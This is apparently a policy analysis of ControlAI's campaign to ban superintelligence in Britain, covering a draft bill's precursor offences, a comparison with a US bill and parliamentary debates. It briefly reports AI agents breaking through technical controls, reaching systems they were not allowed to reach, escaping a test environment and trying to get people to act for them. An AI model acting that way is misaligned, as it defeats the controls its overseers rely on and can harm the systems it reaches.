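The AI must be able to do these things independently, but it still counts as independent if a person rubber-stamps its decisions or supplies what it asks for. Some of the definitions are very broad. An AI has the financial skill if it can raise enough money by itself to buy "services" or "other resources", which could describe a program that runs a small online shop. Dangerous technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which describes every car. A court could exclude ordinary cars because the definition also requires a substantial risk to public safety, but companies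 that use AI to design cars would want clearer wording.

An accelerant is a scientific or technical objective that would make superintelligence much more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as one, which means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has that autonomy if it sets or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the work, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The definition includes the design of AI chips, which Miotti had exempted in 2024.

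This rule is clearer than A Narrow Path's ban on AI having a "major role" in improving AI. An engineer could comply by approving the plan before each stage. But the rule is also easy to get round. The rule on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the rule on research has no such wording. A company might let its agents propose 500 experiments a night and pay someone to click "approve" on all of them.

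None of these precursors would have legal effect until the Home Secretary had described them in regulations. Under the draft, the Home Secretary must do this but has no deadline, although a whistle-blowing scheme and emergency plans are each due within six months. The Act would take effect three months after royal assent, so the main offences could be in force for some time before any skill or accelerant had legal effect. The regulations for the original list would get little scrutiny, since they would stand unless either House objected. Adding a new skill or accelerant would require both Houses to vote for it.

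### The offences

Under clause 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. These include activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill and activities that meet the description of an accelerant. A developer who deliberately made an AI better at hacking would therefore be guilty even if they had never thought about building a superintelligence. They could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to do good, that they had followed a voluntary safety code or that the work was a by-product of other research.

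Clause 7 also covers people who act with reckless disregard for the risk. The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that the work could lead to or facilitate superintelligence. It would also have to show that the developer gave this risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. The draft leaves open whether a developer could rebut that presumption.

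Developers would have to take precautions set by the Home Secretary. They would have to filter out training data likely to improve the four skills, avoid rewarding the model for using those skills, and watch for other abilities that might transfer to them, as when someone who studies how software fails also learns how to attack it. An improvement would count as material if a qualified expert would see it as a meaningful increase. Failing to take the precautions without a reasonable excuse would be an offence in itself. If the failure was connected with the risk, it would also be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

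The Home Secretary would have to publish an explanation of which dangers each of these precautions addressed and why it went no further than necessary, and review that reasoning at least every six months. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. These are sensible safeguards for a field that changes quickly, but the proportionality rule applies only to the precautions. Clause 14, which makes it an offence to engage intentionally in automated AI research, has no exemption for small projects. Read literally, it would cover a student who let an AI agent design and train a program to recognise birds.

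Deploying or operating a superintelligence would be an offence too. The bans would bind the Crown, meaning the government, with no exemption for the intelligence services. Officials who built an AI that could break into foreign networks by itself might be committing an offence, even if they were trying to defend the country.

### Penalties and powers

Anyone convicted of developing or operating a superintelligence, or of automating AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum would be £200 million. For any company with a turnover below £180 million, it would be £18 million, which could easily bankrupt a start-up. If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or about £274,000 a day for the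 company with a £2 billion turnover. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data, code and hardware, and would normally have them destroyed.

The Home Secretary could intervene before a trial in several ways. Inspectors could enter business premises, test an AI system and forbid the company to watch or record the tests, so that it could not train the next model to pass them. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop work if they reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law or was likely to, and that the work created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. They could also issue an emergency direction, even without a breach, when a precursor skill was reaching a level that threatened national security. The direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament.

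These powers come with fewer protections than those in NC12. The draft sets no limit on how long a suspension notice can last, and it provides no compensation or special right of appeal. A company could still ask for judicial review, which examines whether a minister acted lawfully, but the court would not normally decide whether the minister was right about the danger.

The draft also contains mistakes that would matter in court. Clause 20 sets the fine for failing to take precautions, but it refers to clause 13(7), which only requires the Home Secretary to review the published reasoning, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence. Whistle-blowers would get immunity from prosecution "under this Part", but the offences of building superintelligence and automating research are in other parts of the draft, so an employee who reported an illegal project could not be sure of protection.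 A parliamentary committee could quickly correct these mistakes if the bill reached that stage.

### The duty to seek a treaty

Part 5 of the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide treaty that bans superintelligence and restricts its precursors. The treaty should include inspections and ways to induce other countries to join. The Home Secretary would host or co-host a ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report to Parliament annually on progress. The government would also prepare for someone building a superintelligence anywhere in the world. Its plans would cover the army, the police and the continuity of government, and it would rehearse them every six months.

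The draft requires talks with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the UK's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and lets the Home Secretary choose which other countries to approach. But a UK law cannot make other countries agree. The draft does not name China, without which a treaty would be much weaker. Writing in PoliticsHome, Sobel proposed using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, which would at least bring the United States and China to the same meetings.

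### A laboratory in London

Suppose an American company's London laboratory designs and supervises the training of a new programming model on chips in Texas. The new model can usually break into a practice network without help, which the previous one could hardly ever do. The researchers also use AI agents that choose and run experiments overnight and change the training method according to the results. The Act is in force and the Home Secretary has made all the regulations.

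The model's hacking ability is a precursor skill because the model can hack without human guidance, and any expert would call the improvement material. Whether the company has committed an offence depends mostly on why the model improved. If the company trained it to attack networks, it has committed the main offence, even if it had a good purpose, such as selling the model to banks that want to test their own defences.

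If the company only wanted a better programmer, the prosecution would have to prove recklessness. The court would presume a substantial risk because the skill improved. Leaving hacking manuals in the training data, against the regulations, would probably be enough to convict the researchers. They would have a good defence if they had taken every precaution and had no warning, but it would weaken once they saw the test results. If they continued the same training the next morning, they would be proceeding despite a known risk, and each further day would be another count of the same offence.

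The overnight experiments are a clearer case. The agents chose the methods and nobody approved them in advance, so the laboratory was automating AI research under clause 14, whether or not the model became dangerous. The company could argue that an accelerant is an "objective", and that its own objective was a better programming model, not automated research. The wording gives that argument some support, but the draft's list of examples includes AI systems that run research from start to finish, as the agents did. If a researcher had approved each stage the evening before, there would have been no offence under this clause.

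Staff could be guilty as well as the company, because Clause 22 treats anyone who was partly responsible for an offence, or took part in it, as having committed it. An employee's only defence would be to prove that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An office manager who ordered the laboratory's desks could probably prove all three. The engineer who set up the agents could not, having known what they were for. A junior programmer who wrote part of the data software and never asked about its purpose might be unable to prove the third.

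Training the model in Texas would not protect the company, because the London team did the design and supervision. Under clause 38, work takes place in the UK if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. An executive in California who set the London team's objectives could also be liable, because the draft covers people who direct UK work from abroad.

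The company could avoid the ban by moving the whole project to Texas and then selling the finished model in Britain, since the draft forbids deploying a superintelligence but not an AI that is merely good at hacking. Britain would lose the laboratory but still have the model, which is the strongest practical reason for the treaty that the draft calls for.

Without the regulations, most of this case would fail. The law would give no special status to the hacking skill or the automated research, and the prosecution would have to prove from scratch that the work was designed to lead to a superintelligence or carried a substantial risk of doing so.

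### Does the ban reach today's AI?

Critics have raised this question mainly about the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argued in November that it would outlaw the AI that leading companies already make. The bill bans any system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, each of which "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. One characteristic is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and another concerns hacking. Sanders and Casar had themselves said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would make those models illegal.

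Reason also cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The magazine observed that people could argue about whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but that the bill also covers systems that simply automate it. It also objected that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. ControlAI's draft does the same, and its maximum sentence is longer.

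The main criticism applies only partly to the British draft, which bans certain kinds of work on AI rather than possession of a model with a certain ability. A British hospital could keep using today's chatbots, and their makers could keep selling them, unless a court found them superintelligent. The draft would affect the next generation of models. A model that is better at writing software is usually better at attacking it, so almost any improved general-purpose model could trigger the presumption of risk. If nobody can separate the two skills, the precautions would in effect pause much of general-purpose AI development in Britain.

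ControlAI can reply that this is intended, since Clause 1 lists restricting precursors among the Act's purposes. Under a law that applied only to finished superintelligence, the police would have to arrest the makers of a system that could, by definition, defeat the police. Any effective ban has to start earlier, when the systems are still controllable and look much like products people already use. Miotti told The Epoch Times that a law could restrict precursors "while leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications". That carefully worded promise does not extend to general-purpose assistants.

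The reply is good, and it shows that the drafters did not overlook today's AI. But it does not justify every precursor on the list or the scale of the penalties. A security company that builds an AI to find weaknesses in hospital networks before criminals do would face the same maximum sentence as someone trying to build a superintelligence. The draft would be easier to defend if it had a licence for defensive work and a lower penalty for improving a single skill. Lawmakers should also know that the bill would restrict AI development now, which a briefing about machines that could defeat the army might not make clear.

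### How the American bill differs

The American bill goes further in most respects, as the sponsors' summary shows (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

| | ASI Security Bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state's authorities | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
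| Precursors | Bans work that improves listed skills deliberately or recklessly, and automated AI research | Bans systems with any of six characteristics |
| Other advanced AI | Legal, with precautions | Paused until a new regulator sets rules |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Enforcement | The Home Secretary | A new federal department |
| Other countries | Duty to seek a treaty | Policy of seeking agreements, with export controls |

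The American definition of superintelligence is very broad for a permanent ban. A system would qualify if it matched human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Many people would say that the best current models already qualify. The news article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) made the bar sound higher by describing a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The British definition avoids this problem because an AI could match an accountant, a translator and a programmer without threatening the army.

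The other large difference is that the American bill would make companies pause development of the most advanced AI until the new department had written its rules. They would then need federal approval to deploy it. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves the company. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

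Casar has since suggested a narrower law. According to Reason, he said on a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

There is no good evidence that ControlAI helped to write the American bill. Neither the sponsors' summary nor their 3 September announcement (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) mentions the group. Both bills restrict precursors and single out hacking and automated research, but those two abilities concern many people who worry about superintelligence. If ControlAI had supplied the text, the bills' definitions of superintelligence would probably be more alike. Pinsent Masons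 reports that ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. That could refer to Sanders and Casar, but ControlAI was also briefing lawmakers in Canada and Germany.

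## What have Parliament and the government done in response?

Parliament has not turned any of ControlAI's proposals into law. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded on 18 November 2026 that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). Labour has not published the bill it promised in 2024. But ministers now talk about the danger differently. In January 2026 a minister answered a request for an international moratorium on superintelligence by describing what regulators were already doing. By the end of November the prime minister was warning MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

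### Regulation at the point of use

After the 2024 election, ministers relied mainly on existing regulators. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister and later minister for AI, stated their usual position in a written answer of 28 November 2025, saying that the "vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use" (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Under this approach, the medicines regulator checks an AI that reads scans, and the financial regulator watches how banks use AI to approve loans. Nobody has to approve the general-purpose models underneath. AISI tests some of these models, but only with the companies' agreement.

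The approach suits specialised products, because a regulator who knows medicine can judge a program that reads scans. It does not cover models that cause damage before anyone has put them to use, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped a test environment in July 2026. Narayan's phrase "vast majority" left room for the separate law Labour had promised on the few most powerful models.

### A debate about everything

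On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister replies but MPs do not vote on the topic. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened the debate and thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping him prepare, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. ControlAI's only visible involvement was that its staff attended. The Labour MP Sarah Russell noticed them in the public gallery as she told colleagues that nobody fully understands how AI models work. ControlAI makes this point in its briefings, but so do many scientists.

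Mohamed complained that the law regulates sandwiches more closely than it does AI companies. He described a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to target about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. He also warned that developers could lose control of their systems altogether. He asked for an AI bill with cross-party support and suggested a Commons committee devoted to AI.

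But he also spoke about job losses, scams, mental health and data centres' electricity use. Other MPs raised sign-language translation and chatbots that give harmful advice to people with eating disorders, and Russell spent most of her three minutes on bias against women. These are real problems, but a minister can answer a debate this broad by listing laws on fraud, privacy and online safety, without addressing loss of control. ControlAI's rule of talking only about extinction is meant to prevent that.

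Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said the technology secretary had assured the committee the week before that she would legislate where she saw a need, but had not committed to an AI bill. By then, 17 months had passed since the King's Speech promised AI legislation.

### Lord Fairfax's three demands

ControlAI had a much larger part in the next debate, on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of MI5 warned of future systems that might evade human oversight. He said he was "particularly grateful to have had the support of ControlAI" in preparing his speech (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026).

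Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. All three demands go further than the campaign statement and match what ControlAI wants. He thought there might be only about five years left to act, and Baroness Cass, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), feared there might be less.

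Other speakers used material familiar from ControlAI's briefings. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that developers grow modern AI instead of assembling it piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and Dario Amodei's estimate of how little people understand about AI. He also told the committee that many parliamentarians, including many in the room, had called for a ban on superintelligence until people knew how to control it. If he meant the signatories of ControlAI's campaign statement, he overstated their position, because the statement asks for regulation. Goldsmith also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear plants do. Two months later, Sobel proposed a law on such mechanisms.

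Several peers who wanted tighter rules gave different reasons. Baroness Kidron, another crossbencher, was more worried about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. She cited a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had just awarded to Palantir, an American data company. She argued that AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible, not because it had suddenly become clever. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party doubted that today's kind of AI would ever reach human-level intelligence. She spoke instead about power cuts and severed undersea cables, which could disable any service that relied on AI.

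Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that ministers had promised binding rules and then stalled, leaving companies to prepare for measures that might be heavy-handed or might never come. His argument weakens the case for delaying regulation to help business. However, Colgrain did not ask for a ban, and a promise not to regulate would give companies just as much certainty.

### Should Britain seek a moratorium?

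Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Lords debated the question closest to ControlAI's aim. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. Hunt and Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Foster described superintelligence as AI that could outsmart experts, compromise national security and upend international stability. The last two parts also appear in NC12, so she was probably using ControlAI's wording. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the House about ControlAI's campaign and summarised its proposals, including the licences.

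Ten peers spoke before the minister did. Five wanted an international halt or prohibition, while the other five thought it unworkable, at least for now, or undesirable.

Supporters relied heavily on precedent. Hunt pointed out that states agreed to reduce nuclear arms in the 1980s, when relations were at least as bad as they are now, and later banned chemical weapons. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and claimed that every country signed it within two years. In fact, only a few dozen signed at first, and it took until 2009 for every state to ratify. The treaty worked long before everyone had joined, which is still encouraging, but it is not evidence that the whole world can agree quickly.

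Hunt also borrowed an example from Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer. In the 1980s, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. At the time, laboratories could keep embryos alive for only two days, so the limit was in place long before anyone could break it. The limit reassured the public, other countries copied it, and British fertility research did well. This is the best available argument that a medium-sized country can set a rule for the world. It has the same weakness as Miotti's example of human cloning, because no government expected a decisive military advantage from older embryos.

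Hunt and Foster both mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed. That condition means he doesn't have to do anything unless everyone else agrees. But his statement suggests that the companies mainly object to stopping alone, which an international agreement would address.

Clement-Jones made the sharpest criticism of government policy, arguing that regulators could not control a system sector by sector if it was more intelligent than they were. Rules on use work only if people can correct or withdraw a product after it has gone wrong. People could not do that with the kind of AI being debated, so to answer him, the government would have to argue that such AI was far off or could be stopped in time.

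Among the sceptics, Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, because the United States would neither regulate AI nor help others to do so. She preferred making companies report what they were researching and how they used AI, and having auditors check. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, called a moratorium unenforceable after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. He wanted the government to consult on giving AISI a legal right to test companies' models. Lord Patel, also a crossbencher, worried about losing medical research and preferred measured regulation in cooperation with countries such as South Korea and Australia.

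Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligence would be far easier to hide than nuclear weapons, which had spread to North Korea even though they need huge, visible facilities. He expected whoever built superintelligence first to take everything, and he feared North Korea or al-Qaeda winning more than he feared a Western company doing so. But he was arguing against a one-sided halt, while Hunt had asked for an international one. His comparison with nuclear weapons is also doubtful while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Markham did support research into kill switches, which he thought the West should offer to everyone.

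Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not mention a moratorium, which in practice amounted to a refusal. She said that existing regulators were best placed to understand AI in their own sectors, and that AISI had tested more than 30 models and was running a £15 million alignment research programme. She said the government was prepared to take further action but could not speculate about legislation. Tarassenko had asked when ministers would announce a consultation, but she gave no date. She concluded that Britain's resilience depended on being competitive in AI.

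That last point is the main disagreement with ControlAI. If Britain's safety depends on having a strong AI industry, a halt would make the country less safe even if it were possible. Lloyd did not explain how a competitive industry would protect Britain from a system that nobody could control. She also said in the speech that AISI was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control, so the government had not dismissed the risk.

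The Labour peer Baroness Berger asked the government another question on 3 February. By then, the Lords had returned to the subject at least four times in four weeks, counting an exchange about AI on 26 January. The Lords is a good place to get a subject on the record, because peers have time and expertise and do not have to worry about re-election. But it cannot force a government to act, and none of these occasions was a vote on a law.

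### What happened to NC12?

In March, Alex Sobel tabled New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment on emergency shutdowns that he had worked on with ControlAI. It was among the papers when the Commons debated the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 16 June.

MPs almost certainly left the emergency power to shut down data centres out of the bill. On 7 September Narayan summarised the bill as a set of duties on organisations to identify and manage cyber threats, and did not mention a shutdown power. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of AI as one of ten critical gaps in British law. It would hardly have done so if the government had just accepted the shutdown power.

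It is less clear whether the Commons voted on NC12 or Sobel let it drop after the minister's reply. A defeat would have had the same legal effect as dropping it, but a vote would have been a harder test of support than any signature ControlAI has collected, because it would have publicly recorded which MPs were willing to vote for the power against the government's wishes.

Ministers kept to the same answers in the months around that debate. On 20 May an MP asked whether voluntary arrangements with AISI were enough, given the warnings of existential risk. The minister pointed to rules at the point of use and to new powers over unregulated chatbots, neither of which has much to do with existential risk. The exchange is on Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces parliamentary proceedings.

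On 4 June, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked the government to assess the case for an AI bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 16 July, another peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory standards for AI, and the minister replied by talking about investment in infrastructure and AI growth zones (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister had said earlier that the government would "legislate where we need to" and that it still preferred rules for each context.

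### The September incidents and the bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. That summer, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents involving their agents. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that agents had broken through technical controls, reached real systems they were not supposed to reach and tried to get people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for days. One of the incidents had happened at AISI.

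Narayan accepted that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if its capabilities outpaced the methods for controlling it. That was close to what Fairfax and Hunt had been saying in January. But the measures he announced were about defence and preparation, and he did not propose a law on frontier AI. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also said he would consider whether cybersecurity guidance and a forthcoming code of practice should say more about autonomous systems.

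Narayan's explanation of the incidents undermines that choice. He says existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. If so, some of the most capable AI developers and a government institute knew or could have known what to do, and did not do it. That is a strong argument for making the precautions compulsory, but a weaker one for banning superintelligence, because it implies that ordinary security measures still work on today's systems.

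The next day Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce ControlAI's draft ban as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. Stan reports that ControlAI published the letter on its website, so it was involved, but it is unclear whether it wrote the text. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to form "a coalition of the willing" and seek an international agreement. Sobel told the Guardian that he wanted a clear framework under which nobody could create superintelligent AI.

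The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, which was more direct than Lloyd's answer in January but left room for other legislation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied sending Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before. Taken literally, the full range includes a ban, which the government had just rejected, so the phrase is best read as a refusal to commit to anything yet.

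### What happened on 13 and 19 November?

The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November, but almost certainly did not debate it that day. The following week, Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was preparing to open a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes him as saying he was proud to lead "the first ever debate" on the subject in the Commons chamber. He could not have said so if MPs had debated a ban on superintelligence six days earlier.

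This usually happens to Ten Minute Rule bills, because time runs out before the House reaches them. The Commons can still pass a bill at that point without debate, but a single MP can block it by objecting, and government whips routinely do so when ministers oppose a bill. The MP in charge can then name another Friday, with the same prospects. Nothing that followed suggests this bill made progress, and the committee's report of 18 November describes the UK as having no law of this kind.

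Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported on 26 October that Lake's debate would take place that evening. The House probably postponed it, because the November debate would not have been the first if this one had gone ahead in the chamber. By 19 November it had become a Backbench Business debate, for which a committee of backbenchers allots time.

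Lake planned to ask the government to restrict the development of what he called "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and use the G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. He argued that regulation had fallen behind, citing events since the January speeches. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by their systems, and AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. He also cited an engineer who had recently left Anthropic and thought superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within the decade.

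Davies wrote the article on the morning of the debate, so it shows what Lake intended to say but not how the minister replied. Lake's requests closely match ControlAI's. The group may have helped him, but by November many others were asking for the same things.

### Burnham and the G20

The government's largest move was in foreign policy. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that Burnham would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, he promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards common principles and standards. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes him as saying that everyone had heard the warnings and had to take them seriously.

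This came less than two weeks after the letter from the 70 lawmakers. Burnham adopted the forum they had suggested, but offered standards and transparency instead of the ban they had asked for.

Burnham went further on 30 November, when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. He read out the conclusion of a letter from AISI, whose scientists believed, with high uncertainty, that AI on its current course could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham spoke of a dangerous tipping point but added that the outlook was not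 "all doom".

Lloyd had cited AISI's work in January as a reason for confidence in the existing approach, but ten months later it was AISI that most alarmed the prime minister. Its letter is also harder for ministers to dismiss than a campaign group's briefing, because the government created AISI to provide this kind of advice.

Burnham proposes an agreement that EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in the operation of advanced AI, for developers to report incidents, and for independent experts to check safety claims. Burnham also wants to spread the technology's benefits. His office said he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Sam Altman.

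Read strictly, the principle of human control would rule out superintelligence as ControlAI defines it, because people cannot direct a system that can evade its operators. But a government could also sign the compact and let its companies continue on the grounds that they promise to stay in control. Incident reports and outside checks would help governments notice a dangerous project, but someone would still need the power to stop it. The G20 has no such power; it works by consensus, and its members include both the United States and China.

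Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists the obstacles as American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham said the world could not wait that long to act. Neville-Jones's objection from January therefore still applies. A compact weak enough for Washington to sign may do little to restrain American companies, which build most of the leading models.

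### Where is the promised law?

Clement-Jones told the Lords in January that Labour's promise had produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill, and neither appears to have been published since. A parliamentary session ended without the legislation, and ministers have not introduced it in the current one. EconoTimes mentions plans for legislation alongside new reviews of cybersecurity, but a cybersecurity law would not necessarily impose duties on companies that develop frontier models.

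Two parliamentary committees have lost patience with this. In early October a human rights committee of MPs and peers made 20 recommendations, including that developers, not just the businesses that use their products, should have a duty to look for and deal with risks. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the government must reply by about the beginning of December.

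Byrne's committee opened its own inquiry on 13 October. Its first witnesses were former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and later questioned AISI and government officials.

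The resulting report is the most detailed plan for frontier AI legislation to come out of Parliament so far. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about safety. Among the gaps the committee wants the government to close are:

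- a legal right of access to models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- controls on training and on the use of models inside companies before release
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a power to restrict or halt deployment

Much of this resembles ControlAI's brief for a national regulator, especially the controls that apply before release. But the lack of a ban on superintelligence is not among the ten gaps. The committee wants to manage the risks so that the public will trust AI and businesses will adopt more of it, which is also how the government justifies its policy. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour, so ministers cannot treat the report as an attack by the opposition. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. The government normally answers a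 select committee within two months, so its reply would be due in mid-January.

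## How much did the campaign achieve, and how much was ControlAI's doing?

ControlAI has briefed many British lawmakers, and some of them have pressed its case in Parliament. No law has followed, and there is little sign that public opinion has changed. The evidence of ControlAI's role in the briefings and debates is strong, but the evidence that it influenced anything the government has done is much weaker.

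### Briefings, opinion, debates and law

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians. This is credible because anyone can check the names of those who signed afterwards. ControlAI's online list has 120 different people (the Labour MP Kim Johnson appears twice), close to the 125 it claimed in May 2026. Nobody has tested what the lawmakers took in from the briefings, so it is unclear how many of them ControlAI persuaded.

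Public support is harder to credit to the campaign. ControlAI's poll with YouGov found 60% support for a global ban on AI smarter than humans in 2023, a year before the briefings began. Later polls asked about a regulator and safety tests, so they don't measure whether support for a ban has risen. Few people in Britain have acted on their support. ControlAI has roughly 50,000 British subscribers, fewer than the 75,523 registered supporters of Zero Hour, a small climate campaign. A private individual started a petition on UK Parliament's website for international action against superintelligence. It needed 10,000 signatures for a government reply and had 63 at one count in 2026.

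ControlAI's part in Parliament is well documented. It helped Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt with the Lords debates of January 2026, and Alex Sobel with NC12 and the ASI Security Bill. All three are on its list of supporters, as is Ben Lake, who led the Commons debate in November. Without ControlAI, the bill would not exist in its present form, and there would probably have been fewer debates about superintelligence, though not necessarily fewer about AI.

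None of this has become law. Sobel's bill raised awareness, which MLex gives as a common reason for proposing such bills, but it left companies as free to work on superintelligence as before.

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, so they have an interest in the answer, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclosed this and asked readers for criticism.

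They chose the eight for variety and picked well-known, fairly successful campaigns, which makes the test harder for ControlAI than a random sample would. But the eight did not all want the same thing. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, so neither is a good guide to winning over parliamentarians. The Conservative Environment Network and Results UK, an international development charity, count members they gathered over 15 and 40 years. The other four are closer matches:

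- Zero Hour has asked MPs and peers since 2020 to back a Climate and Nature Bill.
- The People's Pledge, launched in 2011, asked MPs to support a referendum on EU membership.
- The Net Zero Scrutiny Group is a set of Conservative MPs who organised open letters against climate targets.
- The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, called for a binding climate law.

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most staff-efficient they found in recent British politics. They also conclude that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. The second conclusion goes well beyond their data. They counted signatures and staff but no costs, and they compared ControlAI with campaigns on climate and Europe, not with other ways of making AI safer.

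### Signatures per member of staff

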